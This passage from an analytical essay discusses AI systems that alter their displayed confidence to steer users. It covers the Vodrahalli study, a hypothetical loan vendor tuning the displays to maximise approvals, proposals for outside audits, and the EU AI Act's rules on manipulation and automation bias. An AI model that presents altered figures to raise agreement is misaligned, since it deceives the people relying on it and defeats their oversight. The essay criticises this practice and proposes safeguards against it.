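The argument that altered outputs correct for people's misreading is also easy to abuse. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their display by minimising a penalty for wrong answers, and they point out that a designer could choose a different penalty. A software vendor paid for each approved loan could use the same method to find the display that produced the most approvals. The vendor could call the result a correction for human error, and a loan officer who saw only the altered figures could not check that claim. People could suspect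 the same of any output that a designer fits to the user, including the output of an ensemble that agrees with people when they are confident.

A designer's good intentions are therefore a weak safeguard. An outside auditor could protect users better by comparing the original estimates, the displayed figures and the outcomes, and by checking whether the alteration improved decisions or only increased agreement with the model. The case for altering confidence is strongest when users' misreading of it is well measured, the designer gains nothing from extra trust, and users know about the policy. Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments did not test whether altering confidence still helps when users know about it.

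### What the EU AI Act says

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with both manipulation and over-reliance. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An altered figure that improves decisions would probably fall outside the ban, while one that pushed officers into ruinous loans might not. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Those duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed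 uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their field of use, Freel and colleagues argue that regulators should also examine how a system presents its outputs, including whether it hides past mistakes.
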